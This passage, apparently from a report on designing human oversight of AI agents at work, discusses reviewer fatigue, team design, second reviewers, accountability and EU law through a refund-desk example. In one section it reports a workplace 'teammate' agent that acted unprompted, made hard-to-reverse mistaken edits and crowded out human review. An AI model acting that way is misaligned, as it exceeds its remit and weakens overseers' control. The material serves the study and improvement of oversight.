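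The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, because people who supervise many agents may already have had demanding jobs, and they reported their own symptoms. But the results suggest that automating dull work may not be enough to prevent fatigue. Where AI replaced routine tasks, Bedard and colleagues found lower burnout scores but no difference in mental fatigue. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, the consulting firm's own summary, says that this use of AI can help people avoid emotional exhaustion. After a day of 40 difficult claims, then, a refund reviewer may be less fed up than after 1,000 easy ones but just as tired.

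*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) describes a similar problem among software engineers. It distinguishes the work of checking an AI's output from the mental strain of processing and refining its suggestions. Each extra round of prompting adds to the strain because the engineer has to switch context again. An employer that counts only the time engineers spend on final review will therefore underestimate the load.

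Another survey, by the software company Glean and academics from three universities, questioned 6,000 workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. They spent an average of 6.4 hours a week supplying AI with context, checking its answers and correcting its mistakes, InternetUA reported in *Замість полегшення — вигорання* (2026). Those who spent disproportionately long on this were 73% more likely to be actively looking for another job. Rebecca Hinds, one of the researchers, said that companies usually neither count nor reward this work. She also described customer support staff who enjoy talking to people but increasingly supervise AI agents instead, much like the tutors who missed their students.

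### Mixing doing, reviewing and repair

An employer can make oversight one part of a larger job. Emery's principles of work design call for variety, but also for tasks that fit together into something like a whole, so adding unrelated chores would not be enough. At the refund desk, one person could take a customer's complaint about a wrong payment, find out where the agent went wrong, and help prevent a repeat.

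The retailer already employs someone in its complaints department. Suppose that person and the reviewer share both jobs. The redesigned desk needs about 32 hours of review a week, so each would spend 16 hours on it. A 40-hour week might look like this:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Deciding referred claims and checking the random sample | 16 |
| Dealing with customers' complaints | 8 |
| Deciding claims without seeing the agent's proposal | 4 |
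| Tracing wrong payments to their causes | 4 |
| Proposing corrections to the agent and testing them on old claims | 3 |
| Discussing doubtful cases with the other reviewer | 1 |
| Breaks and administration | 4 |

The hours are invented, but each activity meets a need that approving payments doesn't. Handling complaints puts reviewers in contact with the people their decisions affect. Tracing mistakes teaches them what a wrong claim looks like, and correcting the agent gives them some influence over next week's work. Deciding claims without the agent's help protects their skill.

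Reviewers would probably do better changing tasks every hour or two than spending whole weeks on one, since a week of difficult claims could be exhausting. Changing after every claim would be even worse, because they would have to rebuild the context each time. No study has established the best interval for people who oversee AI. The coal-face teams that rotated did slightly better than those with fixed jobs, but that is only indirect evidence about desk work.

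A developer who works with coding agents might write some code by hand, review the agents' code, investigate failures after release and improve the tests that the agents have to pass. Many developers already do all of these. The danger is that a manager sees how much code the agents produce and assigns the developer only reviews.

A mixed job makes reviewers less independent, because someone who has corrected the agent may be too ready to believe that the correction worked. Baum and Laux have a similar worry about people who help run the process they oversee. If the retailer has two reviewers, each can check the claims affected by the other's changes. Faas and colleagues raise a subtler problem. Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but people become less able to judge an AI system independently as they learn more of a subject from it.

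### Showing reviewers what they changed

Given the tutors' main frustration, one simple improvement might be to tell reviewers what happened after they stepped in. After the grading workshops, Faas and colleagues similarly suggested showing graders, for example, how many students passed because of their oversight.

At the refund desk, each reviewer could get a short weekly list of payments they approved that turned out to be wrong and payments they stopped that turned out to be legitimate. The list should include both because reviewers who see only the bad payments they caught may start refusing more claims to raise that number, which would hurt honest customers. The list will still be incomplete, since some fraud is never discovered and some customers give up without complaining.

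When a reviewer's suggestion changes the agent's instructions, the retailer can run the old and new versions on the same past claims and show the reviewer which decisions differ. This is more informative than a message saying the feedback "helped improve the agent", and it can also reveal that a change meant to fix one kind of claim has broken another. If the retailer rejects a suggestion, it should say why. The course lecturer had a good reason for holding back the tutors' feedback, but the delay left the tutors wondering whether anyone would use it.

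The tutors also proposed ways to make their work less repetitive. They wanted to group similar conversations and comment once on the whole group, or to give a quick thumbs up or down and write only when they had something to add. Grouping would suit a refund agent that makes the same mistake on 30 claims. The quick rating is riskier, since it could easily become another approve button. Summaries of many conversations would save more reading, but the reviewer would depend on their accuracy.

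More contact with the people affected also reduces their privacy. Tutors who can message students, or discuss conversations with them, see more of what individual students wrote. For the same reason, a retailer that puts reviewers in touch with customers should let the reviewers see only what the case requires.

### Satisfaction and error detection

Better jobs are linked more consistently to satisfaction than to performance. Fried and Ferris (1987) reviewed nearly 200 studies in *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* and found that job features were related to both how people felt and how they behaved. Most of the differences between studies were statistical noise, but the link with performance did vary, apparently depending on how much people wanted to grow in their work. These findings are correlations, and performance in ordinary jobs is not the same as noticing a rare error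 by an AI agent.

Changes that make review more enjoyable can also make reviewers catch fewer mistakes. The tutors liked the filter partly because it let them choose the most interesting conversations. If the assistant made its worst mistakes in long, dull ones, the filter would have made tutors more likely to miss them. Some workshop participants likewise considered checking the answers that were easiest or most fun. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice. The retailer can let reviewers choose the order of their work, but it should pick the random sample itself and make sure somebody checks all of it.

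In the factory studies, prompt feedback on faults improved machine operators' results, apparently because it taught them more, not because it motivated them. For a retailer that can make only one change, feedback on missed errors is therefore more likely to improve detection than variety for its own sake.

Variety could still improve checking indirectly by helping to keep experienced reviewers. A reviewer who hates the job may leave after years of experience, and the replacement may never have handled a claim by hand. This benefit is plausible, but neither Faas study measured it or compared the number of errors caught by reviewers randomly assigned to narrow and mixed jobs.

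## Semi-autonomous groups as overseers

Two people who share review and complaints can learn why refunds go wrong, but they can't fix most of the causes, because the software team controls the agent and the warehouse staff know what customers sent back. Sociotechnical researchers would bring all of them together in a semi-autonomous group, a team that runs a whole piece of work itself within limits set from outside. The coal miners who shared their pay and swapped jobs worked in such a group.

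### Why a group can control more

Trist argues for these groups because they can regulate themselves, noticing and correcting variances on their own. Trist expects that the more key variances a group can control, the better its results and the more satisfied its members will be. Trist also argues that, in most situations, a group can control more of these variances than individuals who each report to a supervisor.

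Suppose a courier changes its tracking codes, and the refund agent starts treating delivered parcels as lost. A reviewer may notice an unusual number of lost parcels, a warehouse worker knows about the new codes, and a developer can correct the agent's instructions. If the three work in separate departments, the reviewer's observation has to pass through managers in each department before anything changes. If they work in the same group, the reviewer can ask the others the same morning.

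Trist also describes two ways to build spare capacity into an organization. One is to keep jobs so simple that workers are cheap to replace. The other is to have people with more skills than their daily work requires, which Emery called redundancy of functions. Seven reviewers who can only approve refunds are easy to replace, but if the agent starts failing in a new way, none of them can deal with it.

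Extra skills also help with ordinary absences. Suppose a group of four has four jobs, and each member is away one day in ten. If only one person can do each job, the group can cover all four on 66% of days (0.9⁴). If each member also learns one colleague's job, so that two people can do each, the figure rises to at least 96%.

Group members don't all need to learn every job. Trist notes that most groups let members choose how many jobs to take on, and that members' skills overlap only partly when the work is too complex for everyone to learn. A warehouse clerk doesn't need to be able to rewrite the agent's instructions, but could learn how to tell when they are producing bad decisions and how to stop the agent.

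The supervisor's job also changes from directing each person's work to managing the group's boundaries, for example by making sure that other departments supply what the group needs. The members manage the work inside those boundaries.

### A group that owns the refund service

At the refund desk, the group could consist of the two people who share review and complaints, the developer who maintains the agent, and a clerk from the returns warehouse. Together they would run the whole service, from the web form to complaint handling.

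No group inside an organization is completely autonomous, so the retailer has to settle which decisions it hands over. Trist recommends a classification by the researcher Gerald Susman, which might apply here as follows:

| Type of decision | The group decides | The retailer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: when and how to do the work | The order of claims, working hours, how to check a claim | How long customers may wait |
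| Self-governance: how the group runs itself | Who coordinates, who learns which job, how to settle disagreements | Pay and the number of staff |
| Self-regulation: keeping the process on course | Who reviews what, which claims the agent may pay alone, when to stop it, how to correct it | The cap on daily losses, the agent's access to other systems |

The group doesn't need all these powers on the first day. Trist observes that such groups take on more decisions as they become more capable, and that production teams often end up setting their own machines and doing some of the maintenance. The refund group might begin by dividing up the review work and stopping the agent when necessary. A few months later, it might start changing the agent's instructions.

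The alternative is a pool of reviewers, where software sends each approval request to whoever is free. Suppose a courier strike makes 60 customers return goods late. In a pool of seven, each reviewer would see eight or nine of these claims among hundreds of others. Some reviewers would refuse them under the written rule and others would make exceptions. Even if each reviewer decided carefully, nobody would notice that the claims had a common cause. A semi-autonomous group could look at the claims together, agree on one policy, and add it to the agent's instructions after testing it on old claims.

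However, the group both runs the refund service and oversees it, a combination that worries Baum and Laux. Trist warns that a close-knit team can also become "self-sealing", or closed to outside influence. If the developer is a popular colleague, the others may be slow to say that last week's correction made the agent worse. Someone outside the group should therefore choose the random sample and check some of the group's decisions.

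### The record of self-managing teams

In *Outcomes of Autonomous Workgroups* (1986), Wall, Kemp and colleagues followed a factory that organized production around such groups. Workers' satisfaction with the work itself rose and stayed higher, but their motivation and individual performance didn't change. The company saved money because it needed fewer supervisors, but staff turnover rose. In *Understanding Reactions to Job Redesign* (2006), Morgeson, Johnson and colleagues point out that the workers also received new training, so autonomy may not explain all the effects. On this evidence, a retailer could hope for more satisfied reviewers and lower supervision costs, but not for better checking.

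Many teams don't last. Trist reports a study of a very large organization that had set up 90 work teams over ten years, of which only two still existed. Layoffs in the mid-1970s recession broke up some. Others, even economically successful ones, faded after their founders left because the rest of the organization didn't support the teams.

Similarly, the new arrangements hardly spread at the Dutch electronics company Philips, which had more than 50 experimental sites in the 1970s. *From Complex Organizations with Simple Jobs to Simple Organizations with Complex Jobs* (De Sitter, den Hertog and Dankbaar, 1997) gives two reasons. Outside experts had imposed standard solutions, so the workers didn't regard them as their own. And the design of the product, the machinery and the accounting system left the groups little room to decide anything. A refund group would also have little room to decide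 if the supplier allowed no changes to the agent's instructions, or if the retailer still judged each member by claims cleared per hour.

Morgeson and colleagues studied a company that moved some of its staff from traditional work groups into semi-autonomous teams. Effort, use of skills and problem-solving improved, with large gains where the company had poor systems for rewards, feedback and information, and no detectable gains where those systems were good. Morgeson and colleagues suggest that teams and good management systems are alternative ways to achieve the same things. In a team, for instance, people can get information from each other that the company fails to supply. The study measured perceptions of how people worked, not their output.

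If that explanation is right, a retailer that already tells reviewers about the errors they missed, and lets them talk directly to the developer, might gain little from a formal group. Forming one would also be risky, since Morgeson and colleagues warn that autonomy is easier to give than to take back.

The benefit of autonomy also depends on the type of work. In *The impact of autonomy and task uncertainty on team performance*, a long-term field study, Cordery, Morrison and colleagues (2010) found that greater autonomy helped teams most when their tasks were uncertain. In *Putting the Team in the Driver's Seat*, Ryu, Neubert and Gonzalez‐Mulé (2022) pooled 69 studies of about 6,000 teams and found that teams with more autonomy tended to function better and, as a result, perform better, but the link was weaker for routine tasks.

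Approving 1,000 nearly identical refunds is routine, so letting seven reviewers organize the work among themselves would probably change little. The work becomes much less predictable once people handle only the claims that need judgment. This suggests a retailer should redesign the workflow before or while creating the group. This is an inference, because the teams in these studies didn't oversee AI agents.

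### Can an agent be a member of the group?

Several companies now sell agents as "teammates" that have access to a team's chat and documents and act without being asked. *Tool or Team-Mate?*, from the German research center RC Trust, describes a 2026 conference paper that distinguishes between what an AI system can do, how people experience it, and what responsibilities it should have. The refund agent does more of the work than anyone in the group, and its human colleagues may come to like it, but neither makes it able to bear responsibility.

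A semi-autonomous group relies on its members to hold each other accountable. When miners shared one pay packet, a man who left a mess for the next shift reduced his own earnings. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) notes that accountability in teams assumes people who care about their reputation, respond to social pressure and can feel shame. An agent has no earnings or reputation to protect, so the group has to control it by other means, such as limits, logs and the power to switch it off.

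Qadri and colleagues studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months, and interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. The agent summarized discussions, filed bug reports, scheduled meetings and sometimes told people off for their tone. The researchers don't think it can be described simply as a tool, because an ordinary tool doesn't start work by itself or assign tasks to people.

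One participant said that when someone asked for help in a group chat, the agent often replied first, and colleagues then assumed the problem was being handled. The participant called this a "bystander effect" and said the agent was no help at all. At the refund desk, a reviewer might post a doubtful claim, get an instant, confident answer from the agent, and have nobody else look at it. To prevent this, the group could require that a claim stay open until a named person has taken it.

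The agent also made work for people. It treated old drafts as current and left many comments in documents about supposed contradictions, which took developers away from their work for a morning. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. When it made a series of mistaken edits, the software had no easy way to trace and reverse them.

Some people stopped speaking freely once the agent was in the chat because they felt watched, and a few moved sensitive conversations to private channels the agent couldn't read. A group that oversees an agent needs its members to share half-formed suspicions with each other, so this reluctance could seriously weaken its oversight. Such groups might be wise to keep at least one channel for people only.

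Several participants said an agent should earn its freedom to act as a new employee does, by first doing easy tasks well. But one pointed out that the agent was very good at some things and very bad at others, a combination rare in people. Its success on easy tasks is therefore a less reliable sign of how it will do on hard ones than a new employee's would be. The refund group could extend the agent's freedom one type of claim at a time, only after checking the agent's results on that type.

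These interviews come from one company and concern one unusually forward agent, and they describe experiences rather than error rates. An experiment gives firmer evidence that the label can matter. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at BCG gave about 1,200 managers 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. The documents were identical except for the stated author, which was an AI tool, an AI employee or a person.

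*Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, compared managers reviewing the work of an AI labeled an "AI employee" with managers reviewing that of one labeled an "AI tool". At companies that already list AI agents on their organization charts, those reviewing the "AI employee" monitored the work 16% less, relied more on further reviews by others, and shifted accountability from themselves to the AI. Managers at other companies showed little such effect, so the label may do harm mainly where an organization has begun to take it seriously.

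*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes the opposite effect, that people hold themselves more responsible for a bad outcome if their partner was an AI than if it was a colleague. In its first study, people imagined approving loans with such a partner. How people assign blame in an imagined case may not reflect how carefully they check a real document.

Workers can also end up responsible for decisions they don't control. Lee (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management and found that some had to explain decisions to the people affected after the authority to make those decisions had moved to an AI system. Naming a human member as responsible for the refund agent is fair only if that person can change what the agent does.

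People also work differently with an agent than with another person. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to create advertisements with either a human or an AI partner. Those with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17% more of the work. They produced 50% more ads per worker, with better text but worse images, and their ads were more alike. Every ad still needed a person to submit it, but people with an AI partner had done less of the work on what they submitted. The experiment measured the quality of the ads, not whether people caught the agent's mistakes.

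### When a second reviewer helps

An employer worried about missed errors may add a second reviewer, but this helps little if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of errors. If their misses are independent, 30% × 30% = 9% of errors get past both. If the second reviewer catches only 20% of what the first missed, 30% × 80% = 24% get past both, compared with 30% for one reviewer alone.

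The second reviewer can catch fewer errors than expected without being lazy, because errors that one person misses tend to be hard for everyone. Say half of all errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 95% chance of catching an easy one and a 45% chance of catching a hard one. Each reviewer still catches 70% on average, but about 15% of errors get past both, almost all of them hard ones.

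People may also put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, which psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews experiments in which people monitored an automated chemical plant. Those working in pairs checked the automation less than those working alone. In one experiment, the two together checked no more than one person did alone. This agrees with Skitka's finding that pairs made as many errors as individuals.

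When people check one after the other, the second person's effort can depend on whether they see the first person's answers. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people inspected the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Second inspectors who could see a highly reliable partner's results checked far less, while those who couldn't see any results kept up their effort.

Cymek then tested people whose only task was to search mammogram-like images for a rare target. When partners didn't see each other's marks, they showed no sign of loafing, and adding a second inspector helped. People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs found 71%. Two independent people with the solo hit rate would have found about 64%.

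In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference from first inspectors was statistically significant. In the last quarter, when the marks stopped and there were nine targets to find, second inspectors found about as many as people working alone. Seeing the first person's answer therefore seems less harmful when the second person isn't busy with something else, though each group had only about 20 people.

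In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the first inspector with a robot. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had apparently inspected the boards and marked what it found. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

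Both groups searched almost all of each board, took about the same time, and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that students in the robot group looked without taking in what they saw. If so, recording how long reviewers spend on each claim would not reveal the problem.

The result could reflect loafing, or it could be another case of people missing what they rarely see. Until the last quarter, students in the robot group had never come across a defect that the robot hadn't marked, while the others had been finding defects all along. Under either explanation, a reviewer who checks work after a reliable agent is in the same position as the robot group.

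The robot was still useful. It missed 5 of 96 defects, so if its partners kept all its correct marks, about 1.8% of defects would have got past both. Students working alone missed about 20%. But if the robot's partners had searched as well as the students working alone, the figure would have been about 0.8%.

These results support giving the refund group a second reviewer who doesn't know the first decision. It would help even more if the second reviewer had different evidence. A warehouse clerk who checks whether the coat came back can catch a lie that two reviewers reading the same paperwork would believe. Cymek also suggests giving people feedback and making each person accountable for their own result, which requires recording each decision separately.

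Even a good second review isn't worth doing for every claim. At the redesigned desk, one in 17 referred claims is wrong. If the first reviewer catches 70% of the errors, roughly 1.8% of the claims are still wrong after the first review. Another nine-minute review costs $4.50 at $30 an hour. If the second reviewer catches 70% of the remaining errors, the review pays for itself on refunds above about $364. If the second reviewer has seen the first decision and catches only 20%, the threshold is $1,275.

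## Authority, responsibility and legal duties of reviewers

Paying for a second reviewer makes sense only if reviewers act on the errors they find. Some approve work they believe is wrong because stopping it would be worse for them than letting it through. Employers can change that, and European law now sets some rules for how they organize oversight.

### Why reviewers approve errors they have seen

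Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, and often sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and in theory they had the power and the understanding to override the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) reports that many employees processed notices without proper review. Their performance targets prioritized the number of notices over accuracy.

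Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that routine acceptance is a rational response to scarce time, productivity targets and hierarchy. A simple model shows why. Suppose a refund reviewer thinks a payment has probability p of being wrong. A reviewer who considered only their own interests would stop it if

p × q × B > e + (1 − p) × F

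where q is the chance that the retailer traces a wrong payment back to the reviewer, B is what the blame would cost them, e is the extra effort of stopping a payment, and F is what it costs them to have stopped a good one.

Suppose the retailer traces one in ten wrong payments to the reviewer who approved it, and that reviewer then spends an hour on awkward explanations. Rejecting a payment requires a ten-minute report, and rejecting a good one also means 15 minutes with an angry customer. Even a reviewer who is certain that a payment is wrong will then approve it, because approving it takes up an average of six minutes of the reviewer's time later, while rejecting it takes ten.

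If the retailer drops the report, the reviewer will stop only payments that are more than about 71% likely to be wrong, which is still too few. If a wrong payment costs the retailer four times as much as stopping a good one, the retailer wants reviewers to stop any payment that is more than 20% likely to be wrong. To lower the threshold to 20%, it would have to cut F to a minute and a half, roughly the time it takes to read why the payment was fine. It shouldn't cut F to zero, because a selfish reviewer would then stop every payment that looked at all odd.

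Most reviewers aren't this selfish, and some will stop a bad payment even when doing so hurts them. But a retailer that relies on them penalizes its most conscientious staff.

### Making it easier to stop

Protected time means that when the queue grows, customers wait longer rather than reviewers shortening their checks. Some decisions take longer to check than others. The *TechDispatch* points out that confirming that a photo shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. The retailer could cap each reviewer at 40 referred claims a day, hold the rest, and stop using claims cleared per hour as a target.

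Approving and rejecting should also take about the same effort, so the retailer could ask for one line of reasoning either way.

A reviewer also needs real authority to stop the work. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could formally override the algorithm. But according to the *TechDispatch*, they had too much work and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

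Reviewers at the refund desk need the power both to stop a single payment and to halt the agent. Because holding refunds for a day does little harm, the retailer can let any reviewer halt all payments without asking, and require a second person's agreement to restart them. An employer whose work can't safely wait would need a manual procedure ready before giving every reviewer that power.

Personal gain is harder to remove, because the person overseeing an agent is often the one who wants its output. If an agent offers discounts to close a sale, for instance, someone with no stake in the sale should approve them, rather than a salesperson on commission. A developer is often the only person who knows what a coding agent is meant to do, so leaving all the oversight to someone else is impractical, but a colleague can approve the release of the finished software.

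Even reviewers with no direct stake in a decision may side with their employer. The *TechDispatch* describes experiments on recruitment and lending decisions that the EU's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

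Finally, reviewers must be able to stop an agent's work in good faith without being penalized if they turn out to be wrong. Suppose a reviewer halts the agent after seeing six refunds go to one address, which proves to be a student residence. The stop was justified by what the reviewer knew, but the retailer should still tell them what it found so that they recognize the address next time.

### The moral crumple zone

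An employer that does none of this may still hold the reviewer responsible when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation.

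On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Soon afterwards, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, a preliminary report by federal investigators said that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Uber's self-driving mode disabled the Volvo's own safety features. Elish cites an assessment that the Volvo would otherwise have braked in time.

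The *TechDispatch* reports that the driver was watching a television show on a phone, and that investigators faulted Uber for doing too little to make sure its safety drivers paid attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operators' only sign of the fault was patients' complaints of pain, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish expects operators to become moral crumple zones mostly right after highly publicized accidents. The argument concerns public perceptions of blame more than legal liability, and it rests on a few famous cases, so we can't tell from it how common the pattern is.

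Passi and Singh think users of AI agents risk the same treatment. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". At the refund desk, the reviewer's name on 1,000 approvals a day likewise suggests more control than anyone could exercise in 29 seconds per claim. Passi and Singh recommend that employers assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene, and arrange independent reviews of failures with access to the relevant records.

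### Which kinds of accountability help

Blaming people after an accident is different from telling them beforehand that they will have to explain their decisions. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested the second approach in another flight-simulator experiment with students. Making students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias, a finding also noted in the review of earlier work in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023). Making them accountable for their response times or steering did not. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported that people who felt accountable for performance or accuracy showed less automation bias.

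So a retailer that makes reviewers answer for the length of the queue shouldn't expect more careful checking.

Accountability worked less well with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable for their performance and strategy checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. But this finding came from a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

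Kupfer and colleagues had people choose job applicants with the help of an AI system that could be wrong. Participants who were told about possible system errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those told that they were responsible for the decision did not. Perhaps a statement about responsibility is too abstract to change what people do, whereas a warning about errors gives them something to look for.

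Two smaller experiments suggest that accountability helps when a decision aid is less reliable, but that it can also slow people down. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, but not among students who were accountable. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* reports that people who expected to justify their strategy for working with an AI agent took longer over the task, which reviewers with no spare time can't do.

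None of these experiments tested people approving the actions of an agent built on a language model. The retailer could apply the findings cautiously by picking two of each reviewer's decisions a week, including approvals, and asking whether they were accurate and how the reviewer reached them. Reviewers would know about these checks in advance, and the checks would happen even if there had been no accident.

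### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask. Second, the policies therefore legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, because officials can point to the human overseer as a safeguard.

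Suppose a welfare agency buys software that wrongly flags many applicants as fraudsters. When people complain, the vendor can say that its software only advises, and the agency can say that a caseworker decides every case. Neither answer addresses whether anyone should use the software, and the caseworker is left in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the failures of a system they had little control over.

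Green proposes that institutions oversee an algorithm before any individual does. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad if it covers every arrangement. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers are "on a tight schedule" (quoted in University of Michigan Ford School, 2025), and an employer can change that schedule. But this hardly counts against the proposal, since an agency whose overseers do catch errors could present the evidence. A more serious difficulty is that public review takes time and could itself become a formality. Public review also has no obvious equivalent in a private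 company, although a retailer could require its managers to make the same two-part case before they launch an agent.

The *TechDispatch* cites Green and recommends public evaluation and approval alongside human oversight. It also says authorities should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights, because a reviewer can't make such systems acceptable.

### Human review as a right

Some arguments for human review don't depend on whether reviewers catch more errors. They count against the idea that only accuracy matters, though they are not direct replies to Green.

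The legal and technology scholar Reuben Binns argues that individual justice means judging a case on its own merits, which calls for human judgment because algorithms generalize from other cases. Others appeal to dignity, arguing that a person who loses a job or a benefit is owed a hearing by someone who can understand their situation and take responsibility for the decision. The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that this justifies a general right to a human decision, since human decisions can also be biased and hard to explain. He would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

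The argument from contestability is more practical. People harmed by a decision need a way to challenge it, which requires an explanation they can use and someone with the power to change the outcome. The *TechDispatch* cites a proposal by Johann Laux that includes the right to go to court.

These arguments support giving the affected person a hearing. They give little support to mass approvals, because a customer whose claim nobody read has not had a hearing, even if the records show that a reviewer approved the decision. At the redesigned refund desk, customers who dispute an automatic refusal get a hearing. This protects their right to object but won't find errors that nobody complains about, so the retailer still needs its other checks.

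### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides the duty of oversight between a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, the organization that uses it. The duties below apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for screening job applicants or scoring people's credit.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them in or specify measures for the deployer to take. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

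- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

The EU AI Act generally requires that when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions, for instance in law enforcement.

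Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. Employers have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

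These duties fall on organizations, so the Act does not make an individual employee answerable for the system. Article 26 doesn't mention time, productivity targets or protection from reprisals. Its terms "support" and "authority" could cover all three, but an employer could read them narrowly. Mitchell and colleagues object more generally that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but hardly consider whether overseers can realistically do it.

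The requirement about automation bias is also modest. A provider could make reviewers aware of the bias and still leave them prone to it, as Skitka's earlier experiment with instructions suggests.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

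### Data protection law and meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Kupfer and colleagues argue that reviewers must actively assess each case, so an employer could not avoid this rule by having someone just click "approve". The *TechDispatch* advises treating a system as automated by default where people rely heavily on its recommendations.

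The *TechDispatch* adopts Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, but makes the organization responsible for meeting them. Besides enough time and freedom from reprisals, it recommends stable jobs with fair pay and healthy hours, relevant expertise, and training that includes examples of the system's mistakes. It is advice rather than law, and the EDPS states that the document does not represent an official policy position.

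In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has told organizations in its AI guidance that reviewers must play an active part, weigh the recommendation against all the available information, and have the authority and competence to reject it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The 840 claims a day that the original refund reviewer approved unread were solely automated decisions by that test.

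### How well the rules fit agents

Many agents fall outside the strictest rules. A refund agent or a coding agent is unlikely to be high-risk under the AI Act, and refusing a $20 refund probably doesn't affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. If so, a retailer would need its own reasons to design good oversight.

The high-risk classification depends largely on what a system is for, so it is hard to apply to agents that can do almost any office work. If a manager asks a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, the agent is then doing high-risk work. Under Article 25, an organization that changes a system's intended purpose in this way can take on the provider's duties, perhaps without realizing it.

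The rules also fit a single recommendation better than a chain of actions. Article 14 refers to overriding or reversing an "output", but an agent may already have sent an email or paid a stranger. The test in data protection law is whether a person took part in the decision, but an agent makes many smaller decisions before it presents one for approval. A recruiter might carefully compare five candidates without knowing that the agent discarded 200 others because it misread a date format. To involve a person meaningfully, the employer would have to add a checkpoint at that earlier step, or at least let the recruiter see and sample the rejected applications.

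Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause errors. If a reviewer halts the refund agent after it pays a customer but before it records the payment, the next run may pay the customer again. A safe stop button would let the agent finish recording the payments it has already made but start no new ones. The provider has to build this in, because a reviewer in a hurry can't be expected to work out which step the agent had reached.

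## Testing whether oversight works

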